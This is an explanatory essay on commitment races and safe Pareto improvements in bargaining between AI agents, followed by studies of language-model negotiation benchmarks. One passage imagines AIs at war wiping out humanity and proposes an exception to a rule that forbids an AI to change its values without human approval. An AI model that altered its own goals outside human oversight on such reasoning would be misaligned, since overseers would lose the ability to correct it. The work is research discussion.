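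A rival that expects even a few others to give in could easily reach that judgment. With a margin of one percentage point, demanding $6 from a party that follows the rule earns $4.94 on average, 6 cents less than demanding $5. Demanding $6 from a party that always yields earns a dollar more. If the rival cannot tell the two kinds of party apart in advance, demanding $6 earns more on average when more than about 6% of parties always yield. Those who follow the rule could deter the rival by refusing more often. If 20% of parties always yield, the rule-followers could accept a $6 demand at most 79% of the time, and each would bear the extra cost of protecting everyone.

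Kokotajlo replied that a party that never gives in cannot be exploited, since nobody profits from threatening it, although others may still harm it. DiGiovanni agreed, but thought the hard part was avoiding the harm. He suspects that such destructive commitments will be rare, because only an agent with unusually extreme values and little to lose would want to make them, but he doesn't think this solves the problem. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* similarly argues that targets may have an advantage if they can cooperate against threats, but that other differences may favour the threateners.

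Soto objects that each side can punish the other for its idea of fairness. Suppose Yudkowsky's rival thinks it deserves more than $5. The rival can check which standard he uses and punish him more the further that standard is from its own. If he responds to incentives, he will adopt the rival's standard, just as his rule was meant to make the rival adopt his.

The refusal formula does not favour equal shares. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* considers a responder who uses it to back a demand for $8. This responder thinks $2 is fair for the proposer, so it accepts an even split only 40% of the time, and that offer earns each party $2 on average. A proposer who cares only about its own money does best to offer the $8. The proposer could also adopt its own probabilistic policy and offer $8 only rarely, which leaves the two in conflict over who should change policy.

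Yudkowsky denies that superintelligences would try to outdo each other in sophistication, with the winner taking $9. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to bargain so that neither gains by being more sophisticated than the other. If an opponent did try to outdo him, he would refuse every offer below $9, however sophisticated the opponent was.

Soto accepts that superintelligences could behave this way but asks why most of them would. The view that nobody should profit from out-thinking an opponent is an idea of fairness that another agent may not share. A young superintelligence might believe that most others will predict its behaviour and adapt to it, and so want to be stubborn. When Yudkowsky refuses a stubborn opponent's demand, both of them suffer.

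### Acting on the policy that looked best beforehand

An agent with a policy of refusing $4 needs a reason to follow through when accepting would leave it better off. An updateless agent has one, because it keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned of the offer.

The standard illustration of updateless choice is a bet with someone who can predict your choices. They toss a coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they pay you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After heads, paying only loses $100, so an agent that considers only its present situation keeps the money, and a good predictor never pays it anything. An updateless agent pays because that policy looked best before the toss. It can refuse an unfair offer for the same reason, if refusing looked best before anyone made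 a demand.

Some people think a fixed policy of refusing unfair demands ends the race. Agents race because they fear that learning about a rival's commitment will make them yield. In a comment on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent has no such fear, because it will respond to anything it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. Another commenter concludes that updateless agents should never be in a commitment race. If such an agent learned that a rival would go straight in Chicken, it would also go straight often enough to make the rival regret it.

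Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but says they still have to decide in advance which information should affect their actions. An agent that responds to its rivals' commitments can avoid some collisions, but rivals may exploit its responsiveness. Ignoring those commitments makes the agent harder to exploit but more likely to collide. Which policy looks better depends on the agent's initial beliefs.

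Suppose an agent can choose between two policies for dividing $10. A firm agent demands $6 whatever it learns. A flexible agent accepts $4 from a firm one and splits the money equally with another flexible one. Two firm agents get nothing. If an agent initially thinks 90% of others are flexible, it expects to get $5.40 by being firm and $4.90 by being flexible. If it thinks only 70% are flexible, it expects $4.20 by being firm and $4.70 by being flexible. Two agents that both start with the 90% estimate will both choose to be firm. Even if each learns when they meet that the other is firm too, both will still demand $6 and get nothing.

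Soto therefore thinks the race moves into the agents' earliest beliefs. He calls such a belief a trapped prior because the agent never lets later evidence change how it acts on that belief. An agent may form these beliefs while still immature and choose a policy that a wiser version of itself would have rejected.

Greater intelligence may not solve this. Soto points out that as an AI improves at Go, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of itself does not, because the copy improves too. Smarter bargainers can find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more. He does not rule out that the improvement in cooperation will dominate, but he has seen no convincing argument that it will.

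One commenter suggests that agents should learn freely from their own calculations and be updateless only about what they observe. Thinking longer would then never disadvantage them, so they would have no reason to commit before thinking. Soto replies that calculations and observations are hard to separate, and that some agents may still choose to exploit those who keep thinking. A procedure for choosing which information to use faces the same difficulty. Rivals can exploit a procedure that takes everything into account, and an agent whose procedure ignores something must have decided beforehand that ignoring it was safe.

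### Leaving room for what nobody had thought of

Open-minded updatelessness is a middle course in which an agent normally keeps to the policy that looked best at the start, but reconsiders when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. It then asks what it would have chosen at the start if it had known of that possibility.

This could have helped Kokotajlo's AGIs. If one of them had never heard of its rival's standard of fairness, it could ask which commitment it would have made had it known that reasonable agents use both standards. It would not have to give in just because its rival had committed, so it would keep some protection against bullies.

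The agent still has to decide how open-minded to be. A rival could present a self-serving argument as a new consideration, or leave no time to reflect, like a car dealer whose price is good only today. A defender of the idea, commenting on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that if the agent knows of a specific reason why others might punish its open-mindedness, and thinks such punishment likely enough, following the approach can itself mean making an exception. If it knows of no such reason, on this view, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will do more harm than good. Soto sees the approach as a search for partial commitments that look safe given what we now know, not as a way to escape the trade-off between learning and holding firm.

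### A solution that its author came to doubt

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argued that the race involves much less time pressure than people suppose. A superintelligence can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it looks at what the other side has done. Each side would know that the other was doing the same, so neither could expect to frighten the other into yielding with an extreme demand, and both would aim for about half. In theory, a simple agent that never backed down would win, but the essay argued that such agents have little power in practice unless someone more intelligent made them, in which case the bargaining is really with their maker.

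By 13 April, the author was less certain. The plan requires each side to think carefully about its commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be swayed by its threats. The author still gave the plan a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw.

The flaw is that each party appears to gain by adding an exception to its commitment. Under this exception, it yields to any rival that bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing that the party would yield. This saves the party from pointless fights with such rivals, and it does not seem to encourage ultimatums, because the exception excludes rivals who were influenced by it. But if parties do add it, an agent that binds itself to an extreme demand without knowing that others would yield will win, and the race may start again.

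A commenter argued that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, even if the agent that made it can no longer change its mind. The commenter considered predictions that others will yield anti-inductive, because people change their behaviour once somebody exploits it. If most immovable agents had once been greedy bargainers who hid their origins, others would begin to suspect all immovable agents and refuse them. The author thought this might be right but was unsure how a refusal could influence a simpler agent that could not predict it. Perhaps the two agents' decisions share some simple steps that even the simpler one can foresee.

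The author still defended a more modest claim, that a suitable penalty can keep a small clash from becoming a disaster. In the essay's example, each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Without the second penalty, a party could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone timid and still keep 49% if the gamble failed. Each side's losses lead it to penalize the other further, but the process stops when each has 47%, so demands that exceed the pie by two percentage points destroy 6% of it. The same rule is much harsher when the demands exceed the pie by more. If both sides commit to 60%, each ends up with 20%, and if both commit to two thirds, nothing is left.

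## Ways to limit the damage when demands clash

Bargainers can try to change what others ask for by refusing unfair demands or penalising overreach. They can instead keep their demands and agree to do something less destructive than fighting if those demands turn out to be incompatible. Other remedies slow commitments down or make them easier to withdraw, so a clash need not be final.

### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

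Suppose two countries claim the same desert and leave the dispute to representatives, who can occupy it with soldiers or with unarmed officials. Soldiers can always drive out officials, so the representatives would normally send soldiers, and if both did, there would be a battle. The two governments could jointly order their representatives to send only officials and to treat a scuffle between officials as if it were a battle. The representatives would then face the same choice as before, so they should occupy the desert or hold back just as they would have, but if both occupy it, the result is a scuffle instead of a battle.

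This arrangement is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), where the original players can tell their representatives to ignore some options and to value outcomes differently. The governments don't have to agree on who should get the desert, or even who probably would. They only have to assume that their representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that the representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way.

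DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives two examples of methods that AI systems might use to limit the damage when their demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, published the agenda in April 2026.

In one example, simulated conflict, the parties bargain as they otherwise would but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. In Gartzke's example of a dispute over $100, fighting costs each state $20, so a war is worth $50 to a state with a 70% chance of winning and $10 to its opponent. A lottery for the whole $100 with the same odds is worth $70 and $30, because neither state pays to fight. But the states have to agree on the odds, and one that is very confident in its army may not accept them.

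The other example is a surrogate goal, which a party gives its bargaining AI to deflect threats. Suppose a criminal threatens to wreck a company's data centre unless it pays 30. Carrying out the threat would cost the criminal 10 and the company 100. If the company's AI pays 60% of the time, the criminal gains 14 on average and the company loses 58.

The company could redesign its AI to care about a worthless statue, which the criminal can smash at a cost of 9 to himself. If the AI gives in to threats against the statue as often as it would have to threats against the data centre, the criminal does slightly better by threatening the statue, gaining 14.4 on average. The company now loses only 18 on average, because the statue's destruction costs it nothing.

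This works only if the AI keeps giving in to threats against the statue. The company would prefer it to refuse them all, but then the criminal would go back to threatening the data centre. The criminal therefore needs evidence that the AI's goals have changed and that nobody will overrule it. If the evidence is imperfect, DiGiovanni suggests that the AI could concede more readily to surrogate threats, to compensate the criminal for the risk.

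A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than the strategies it replaces, but a party may still prefer a third option. For instance, one of the governments might do better by telling its representative to be more aggressive. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for such schemes.

### Renegotiation, step by step

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when parties who care only about their own expected payoff would each choose to take part. Their parties bargain through programs that can read each other's code. As Alice and Bob showed, this ability does not prevent incompatible demands, since a party may prefer not to adapt to what it reads. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a second stage that begins only if the demands clash:

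1. Each party submits a default program, which contains its original way of bargaining, together with a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones.
2. Each program checks whether the other also renegotiates. If it doesn't, the first program just follows its default.
3. If both renegotiate, each works out what would happen if the two defaults met. An efficient deal stands.
4. If the defaults would clash, the programs compare the replacements that their rules propose. If these match, they carry out the replacement.
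5. If the replacements differ, the original clash goes ahead.

In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands that its own values make up half of the successor's. The other demands 80% for its values and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both programs then propose that each side try to take over without doomsday devices. The AIs still fight, but less destructively than they would have without renegotiation.

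The obvious weakness is the fifth step. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes two countries that would both rather settle a territorial dispute by lottery than by war. One will accept only a lottery with the same odds as a war, and the other insists on even odds. If neither yields, they go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

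### A floor under the losses

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap where neither party could do better without the other doing worse.

Suppose two parties each demand 60% of a pie, and both get nothing if their demands clash. Neither can use more than 60%, so the efficient divisions run from 60-40 to 40-60. Each party gets at least 40% in any of these divisions, which is what it would have had by conceding.

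The first party can safely add to its set every outcome that gives its rival exactly 40% and itself anything from 40% to 60%. The second party can do the same with the roles reversed. The two additions overlap only at the outcome where each party gets 40%, which wastes a fifth of the pie instead of all of it.

The offer is safe because the rival never gets more from it than it would by giving in. Offering an even split as the fallback would be riskier, since a rival who was ready to accept 40% might then hold out for 50%. Each party can also make its set depend on the other's program. It can offer the 40-40 outcome only where it would otherwise do worse, so that it doesn't spoil a better deal with a more accommodating rival.

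The guarantee is weaker when any division is possible, because an efficient division can then leave a party with nothing. Two parties who both demand 60% may therefore still end up with nothing. The guarantee helps only if conflict is worse than total surrender. If a clash would be as bad for each party as losing half the pie, renegotiation saves them that loss. As Macé and colleagues put it, two sides that would each rather yield to any demand than be annihilated will avoid annihilation.

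In general, the method cannot guarantee more than this floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that parties with some beliefs will do no better than the floor, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

### What the parties have to believe

The result assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently, and can read each program well enough to tell that it follows the agreed format. They also have to agree on how to choose from the overlap, although DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that no party has a reason to prefer one method to another.

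The more questionable assumption is that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. It requires that, if renegotiation fails, a rival responds to the party exactly as it would have responded to the party's default program. It also requires that, if the party adds the safe outcomes to its set, the rival responds only by adding safe outcomes of its own, if it responds at all. Renegotiation then never makes a party worse off, so parties that favor it when otherwise indifferent will use it.

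DiGiovanni's case for the assumption is that a party can offer the fallback only to rivals who don't bargain harder because of it. A rival who did would lose the fallback, and with it the reason for bargaining harder. But the agenda acknowledges two problems:

- A rival may deliberately avoid reading the details of a program, for fear of being exploited, and respond only to whether it renegotiates at all. It might then treat everyone who renegotiates as a soft target.
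- The published version of the set-based program offers the fallback to any rival that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively that rival renegotiates. DiGiovanni thinks that making the offer conditional would fix this, but still has to confirm that the formal argument works.

### When a softer conflict invites higher demands

A party that expects a clash to do little harm has less reason to avoid one. This is similar to what economists call moral hazard, where having insurance can make people careless.

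In the earlier model of the race, where the demand is 0.8 of the pie and a clash does each party damage equal to a whole pie, each averages 0.44. If a remedy removed this damage and nobody changed their behaviour, the average would rise to 0.48. But the model predicts that each party would then commit 60% of the time instead of 20%, which would lower the average to 0.32.

A party has reason to refuse a safe Pareto improvement if taking part would lead its rival to demand more. The proposed answer is participation independence, a condition the rival meets if it makes the same demands it would have made had the party refused. Taking part then leaves the party in no worse a bargaining position than refusing would.

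Parties that choose their programs independently automatically satisfy participation independence, because neither choice can respond to the other. But both parties in the example could satisfy it and still commit 60% of the time, because each expects the other to take part. DiGiovanni therefore considers a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, under which a party demands only what it would have demanded had it known in advance that its counterpart would not take part. A party that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% without the prospect of a softer conflict, satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

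The difference matters most when some rivals refuse the remedy. A party that raised its demand because it expected the remedy to limit the damage is then more likely to end up in a real conflict. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents need to meet the stricter condition, which may require developers to plan more carefully how they build an AI.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation and surrogate goals both require a party to see how its rival makes decisions. That is hard when software makes the decisions, and probably impossible when government officials do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements that need only commitments an outsider can check afterwards from the parties' actions. A court could enforce such commitments, or the parties might keep them to protect their reputations.

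In the main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or making an announcement. Neither would normally claim the other's established waters as well, because the international outrage would make that a mistake.

The countries agree to settle the matter with a token game. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. Writing a word has no direct effect, but the countries have agreed in advance what to do after each combination. If only one wrote "navy", for example, they hold a lottery that gives that country a two-thirds chance of taking the whole seaway unopposed and the other a one-third chance. The whole seaway is worth 8 to the country that gets it and −1 to the other, so the lottery is worth an average of 5 to the country that wrote "navy" and 2 to the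 other.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the real dispute | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v in the real dispute becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve by tossing a coin between war and joint control.) Because the same formula applies to every payoff, each country has the same reasons to choose "navy" as before. If the agreement made only war less harmful, "navy" would become more attractive. The token game therefore guards against moral hazard, provided the countries play it as they would have played the original.

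The two countries might have been unable to agree on a single outcome. If each expected to send its navy unopposed and get 5, they would together want 10, but no outcome is worth more than 7 in total. Both can accept the token game because each does at least as well in it as in the real dispute, whoever is right about how that dispute would have gone.

Token games of this kind cannot help in ordinary Chicken. When one driver goes straight and the other swerves, neither can do better without the other doing worse, so the token game cannot change those payoffs. There are two such outcomes, so each driver has two fixed payoffs, and the only linear formula that preserves both also preserves every other payoff. Many commitment races have the same structure, because when one party wins the race, the resulting deal is efficient.

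If both drivers could prove what they would have done by default, they could agree to do something better whenever those defaults would lead to a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such agreements can improve any game in which the default might be inefficient, including Chicken. They acknowledge that credibly revealing one's default is a strong requirement.

Payments can also help. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the parties pay each other according to the token outcome. In a version of Chicken where one driver gains more than the other from going straight alone, payments can reduce that driver's loss in a crash from 9 to 6 without changing anything for the other driver. In 50,000 random games of each size tested, token games were useful far more often with payments than without them. But payments also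 tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt.

If the two drivers gain equally, payments between them don't help, but selling a bet to an outsider can. Suppose every outcome except a crash is worth 6 to the drivers in total, while in a crash each loses 9. The drivers sell a security that pays 24 if both choose "straight" in the token game. If that happens, they carry out an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing and pay the buyer 24, so together they lose 18, the same as in a crash. A buyer who thinks this will happen once in 36 games should pay up to 0.67 for the security, and the drivers share the money.

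Choosing "straight" is therefore as dangerous for the drivers as before, but their loss now goes to the buyer instead of being destroyed. The buyer must have no way to influence the game. The drivers must also be able to pay, so two states could hardly sell a security that pays out the full cost of a nuclear war.

### How early AI systems could rule these remedies out

If safe Pareto improvements benefit everyone, advanced AIs might adopt them without help. DiGiovanni thinks this is likely but not overwhelmingly likely, because early AIs or the people in charge of them might mistakenly rule them out.

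A hasty commitment could prevent an AI from using measures that limit the damage. If an AI binds itself to punish anyone who refuses its demand, and leaves no room for a substitute punishment, it can't later agree to a simulated war. A sensible safety rule might also block these measures, such as a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, which developers could adopt if they worry about losing control. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal because nobody would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

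Early decisions could also remove the other side's reason to take part. A surrogate goal may work only if a party adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. If the company in the earlier example decides how its AI will respond to threats against the statue before the AI adopts the goal, it has nothing at stake in that decision, and the criminal has good reason to distrust it. An AI that adopts the goal first has something at stake when it decides how to respond. Persuading a rival to renegotiate may also be harder once one side has committed, although researchers haven't yet worked out the theory for parties that move in turn.

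The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out these remedies, compile a checklist of risky decisions, and persuade AI companies to keep the option open where this is easy. It accepts that evidence from current models may not apply to later ones. A checklist would also help little if most of the danger comes from the race itself, because parties would commit before they had time to consult it.

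### A delay before commitments bind

The "boomerang" protocol acts on the race more directly, by giving a player who has committed one chance to undo the commitment. The name refers to the game of Chicken, where the classic way to commit is to throw the steering wheel out of the window. Under the protocol, the wheel comes back once and the driver can catch it.

In one scheme, everyone registers commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each one. No commitment binds until a fixed period has passed. Before the period ends, each party submits a coded decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. The code hides the decision and prevents the party from changing it. A party may make its decision depend on another party's only if it registered its commitment after the other party did.

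Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight alone gains 10, and one who swerves loses 20. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same without having seen her commitment. Without the protocol's delay, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice does not." If Alice keeps her commitment, Bob swerves. If she withdraws, he goes straight and gains 10.

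This conditional decision serves Bob at least as well as always standing firm, unless Alice might withdraw because she guesses that he will stand firm. To stop Bob from exploiting that possibility, the protocol keeps decisions secret and lets anyone who learns one early cancel the commitment. Otherwise the parties would start a new race to prove that they would not withdraw.

The delay also gives the parties time to find a better deal. Bob might offer that, if Alice stops her car, he will stop too, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose only 1 instead of 20. A further rule lets Bob make Alice's decision depend on whether he keeps this later promise, so she can safely give up her advantage.

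The protocol still rewards speed, since whoever registers first usually gets the larger share, but it makes the race less likely to end in disaster. Its greatest weakness is that a party can commit outside the shared system, so it works only if that system is so much easier to use or more credible than the alternatives that nearly everyone uses it. A party could also convince its rival that it will stand firm by handing its sealed decision to an intermediary known to be reliable, without giving anyone the proof needed to cancel the commitment.

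### Putting a price on withdrawal

Commitments could instead let either party withdraw by paying a penalty. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) proposed this for automated trading between self-interested agents in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*. Each contract sets a penalty for each party, and either can leave at any time by paying theirs to the other. A penalty of zero means there is no commitment, and a very high one makes the contract binding.

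Contracts with withdrawal penalties were meant to let agents respond to better offers that arrive after they have signed. Suppose a firm has agreed to pay a supplier 10 for a job, with a penalty of 2 for whichever side withdraws, and then finds someone who will do it for 6. It can gain 2 by leaving. But if the supplier has also found a better offer and leaves instead, the firm saves 4 and collects the penalty, for a gain of 6. If the firm has to decide before the supplier does, and gets only one chance, it should stay whenever it thinks the chance of the supplier leaving is more than one third.

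Both parties may therefore keep a contract that they would be better off ending. Sandholm and Lesser show that the option to withdraw can still raise both parties' expected payoffs and allow deals that at least one of them would otherwise reject.

These contracts were not designed for commitment races, but letting a party pay to withdraw could make a clash less final. Suppose two parties have each committed to demanding 0.7 of a pie, and either can withdraw by paying the other 0.1. The one that withdraws accepts 0.3 and keeps 0.2 after the payment, while the other gets 0.8. Both prefer this to a clash in which they get nothing, but each would rather the other withdrew. They are still playing a kind of Chicken, though either can withdraw until the deadline.

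If the penalty were more than 0.3, withdrawing would be worse than getting nothing. The other party could still rescue the deal by waiving part of the penalty. Schelling saw that a commitment is weaker when the opponent can waive the penalty, but here that also makes the commitment safer. Making withdrawal easier has the same drawback as any other way of making conflict less harmful, because a party that can retreat with little loss risks less by making an extreme demand.

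### Learning to commit together

A third approach prevents any party from binding itself unless the others do too. In Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues' *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), each AI agent starts every round by proposing an action for itself. It then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. The system makes the agents carry out the plan if they all commit; otherwise, they all act freely.

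The agents learn by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. Each agent also takes into account how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit, whereas most learning methods treat other agents as part of the environment. In one version, training also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than no agreement would.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method in four games:

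- In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. Without a joint commitment they always defected, as did agents trained independently.
- In a game on a grid, each agent was tempted at every step to advance towards the other's starting point, though both did better by staying away. Agents using the new method learned to stay away, while those using the rival methods did not.
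- In a repeated game of conflict, one agent could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, so no deal for a single round could help both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and each gained 1 every two rounds.
- In a game where agents could contribute to a common fund or free-ride on others, groups of two, three, five and ten agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

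In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents also refused to cooperate with a partner that proposed to defect, so a hostile agent could not easily exploit them.

These results show that self-interested agents can learn to use a commitment system well, but they are less informative about commitment races because most of these games have one obvious cooperative outcome to propose. Bargainers who disagree about who should get 60% could keep rejecting each other's plans. They would then be back in the original game, where the method does nothing to limit the damage. The number of possible joint plans also grows exponentially with the number of agents, and each plan can only list specific actions, whereas many real agreements are more complicated.

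### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ most in what the parties must be able to see, and in what they must set up beforehand.

| Remedy | Mutual inspection | Trusted registry or enforcer | Prior agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goal | The threatener must verify the new goal | None | None, but the target must adopt the goal early |
| Renegotiation programs | Each party must read the other's program | Something must run both programs as written | A shared format |
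| Token game | None | A court, or a reputation worth protecting | What to do after each token outcome |
| Boomerang protocol | None | A registry that nearly everyone uses | The registry's rules |
| Price for withdrawal | None | Someone to collect the penalty | A contract that sets the price |
| Joint voluntary commitment | None | A system that enforces unanimous plans | Consent to each plan |

Two AIs that meet as strangers, with no court or registry above them, could use only the first two remedies, and only if they can inspect each other well. Human institutions are better placed to use the others, which don't require rivals to inspect each other but do require rules set before the dispute. The best time to set these rules is probably before anyone knows who will be fastest, because a party that expects to win the race has little reason to accept a delay.

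## How present AI agents bargain

AI agents already negotiate for companies. Walmart, for example, uses an automated platform for supplier contracts that are too numerous for its staff to negotiate individually. Researchers have also run hundreds of thousands of practice negotiations between large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In most of these experiments, either side can change its offer until the last round. We can therefore learn from them how well firmness and bluffing work, but little about commitments that an agent cannot undo.

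Newer, stronger models have since replaced most of those tested, so the exact rankings matter less than whether an agent's success against some opponents predicted its success against others.

### Firm demands and failed deals

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models haggled over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each buyer had a secret maximum price, each seller had a secret minimum, and they had up to ten rounds to agree. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, in 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the items, some price would have benefited both sides.

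The most successful model, OpenAI's o3, made the most extreme opening demands. As a seller, it first asked for about three times its minimum price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller. When a deal was possible, o3 reached one 96% of the time, the highest rate of any seller, and kept 77% of the gains from trade. Its opening demand was a bluff, so it prevented few deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller and kept 73% of the gains, but it reached agreement least often, at 92%.

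Conceding quickly did not secure more deals either. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it got only 24% of the gains and failed to reach a deal 14% of the time, more often than any other buyer.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, which generally made them firmer. Before this training, the larger one reached a deal with GPT-4.1 in 97% of its negotiations as a seller and kept 39% of the gains. Afterwards it reached a deal only 49% of the time. Its share of the gains in those deals did not exceed 68% in any price range, and it would have needed about 78% to earn as much overall as before. A second stage of training raised its deal rate to 99% but lowered its share to 40%. In that stage, the model received no more reward for refusing a bad deal than for accepting one, so training favoured closing deals. An agent's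 firmness may therefore depend on training details that its developers did not think of as bargaining policy.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that compared a much wider range of styles. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations over a table, a chair, a rental contract and a job. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and forcefulness). An agent could be both warm and dominant.

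Warm agents did better on average because they reached more deals, but in the rental and job negotiations that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents claimed more value in the price negotiations, but they reached an impasse more often, which reduced their advantage. For example, an agent that got 60% of the value in its deals but reached a deal only 70% of the time would average 42%, slightly less than the 43.2% for an agent that got 48% and reached a deal 90% of the time.

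Which style does better depends partly on how much is lost when bargaining fails. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns, and a refused offer wasted only one turn. Conventional programs that calculated the most profitable offer earned more than the 216 human players and the two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though other players often refused the programs' offers. The language models made generous offers that were seldom refused. However, each kind of player traded only with its own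 kind, so the results do not show which would have done best in a mixed group.

### Do winners keep winning against other opponents?

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament that provides a simple test of whether a good record predicts future strength. The table shows each model's average share of the possible gains, with failed deals counted as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
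| o3 | 46% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 55% |

Sellers usually did better than buyers, probably because they named the first price. The two best buyers were also the two best sellers, but DeepSeek-V3 came third as a buyer and last as a seller.

A strong model's share of the gains also depended heavily on its opponent. As a seller, o3 kept 88% against Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68% against a copy of itself. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, while o3 never sold at a loss to its copy. Someone who had only seen o3 negotiate with weaker models would have overestimated how well it would do against an equal.

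These conditions were unusually favourable for predicting future strength from past results. The organisers chose the pairings, and the models had no information about each other's earlier negotiations. Opponents therefore could not avoid o3, make it a better first offer because of its record, or copy its methods, as parties to real disputes often can.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on cases from a business-school negotiation course. The study collected more than 25,000 transcripts of models negotiating with each other, along with 167 sessions involving students. Some cases concerned only price, while others covered several issues that the parties valued differently, such as salary and starting date.

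A model's rank in bargaining over several issues was a poor guide to its rank in bargaining over price alone. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first with several issues but eleventh with only a price, against the same 12 opponents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from fifth to twelfth, while o4-mini-high rose from last to eighth. The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Some neighbouring models were too close to separate, which would weaken the correlation, but this does not explain a gap as large as Claude Opus 4.5's.

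GPT-5's advantage over other models partly carried over to people. In bargaining over a price, it averaged 63% of the pie against other models, the highest of any model, and it took 60% against students in another price negotiation. In a hiring case with seven issues, the students averaged 54%, although the difference from an even split could be due to chance. GPT-5 had planning aids in this case, and with them it had led the other models in negotiations over several issues. But the students had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, so they may have been much harder opponents than untrained people.

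A model's rank against other models is also a poor guide to how much value two copies of it might waste when they bargain with each other. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiated a job offer, they achieved 80% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 87% for pairs of students and 96% for two copies of GPT-5.

General ability may predict future bargaining strength better than a record of wins, but the evidence is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compares more than 30 models in over 5,000 negotiations. More capable models created larger joint gains and also took more from weaker opponents. The difference in ability had a more stable effect in bargaining over treaties than in dividing items or choosing how to spend a shared budget. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that better models did not negotiate better.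 The four models it tested tended to start near one end of the range of possible deals and to aim for a fixed point, whatever their bargaining power. The two studies used different games and measured ability differently, so neither clearly refutes the other.

### When users can choose different agents

A tournament measures how well an agent does against the mix of opponents that entered. If people saw the results and sent similar agents to the next tournament, that mix would change.

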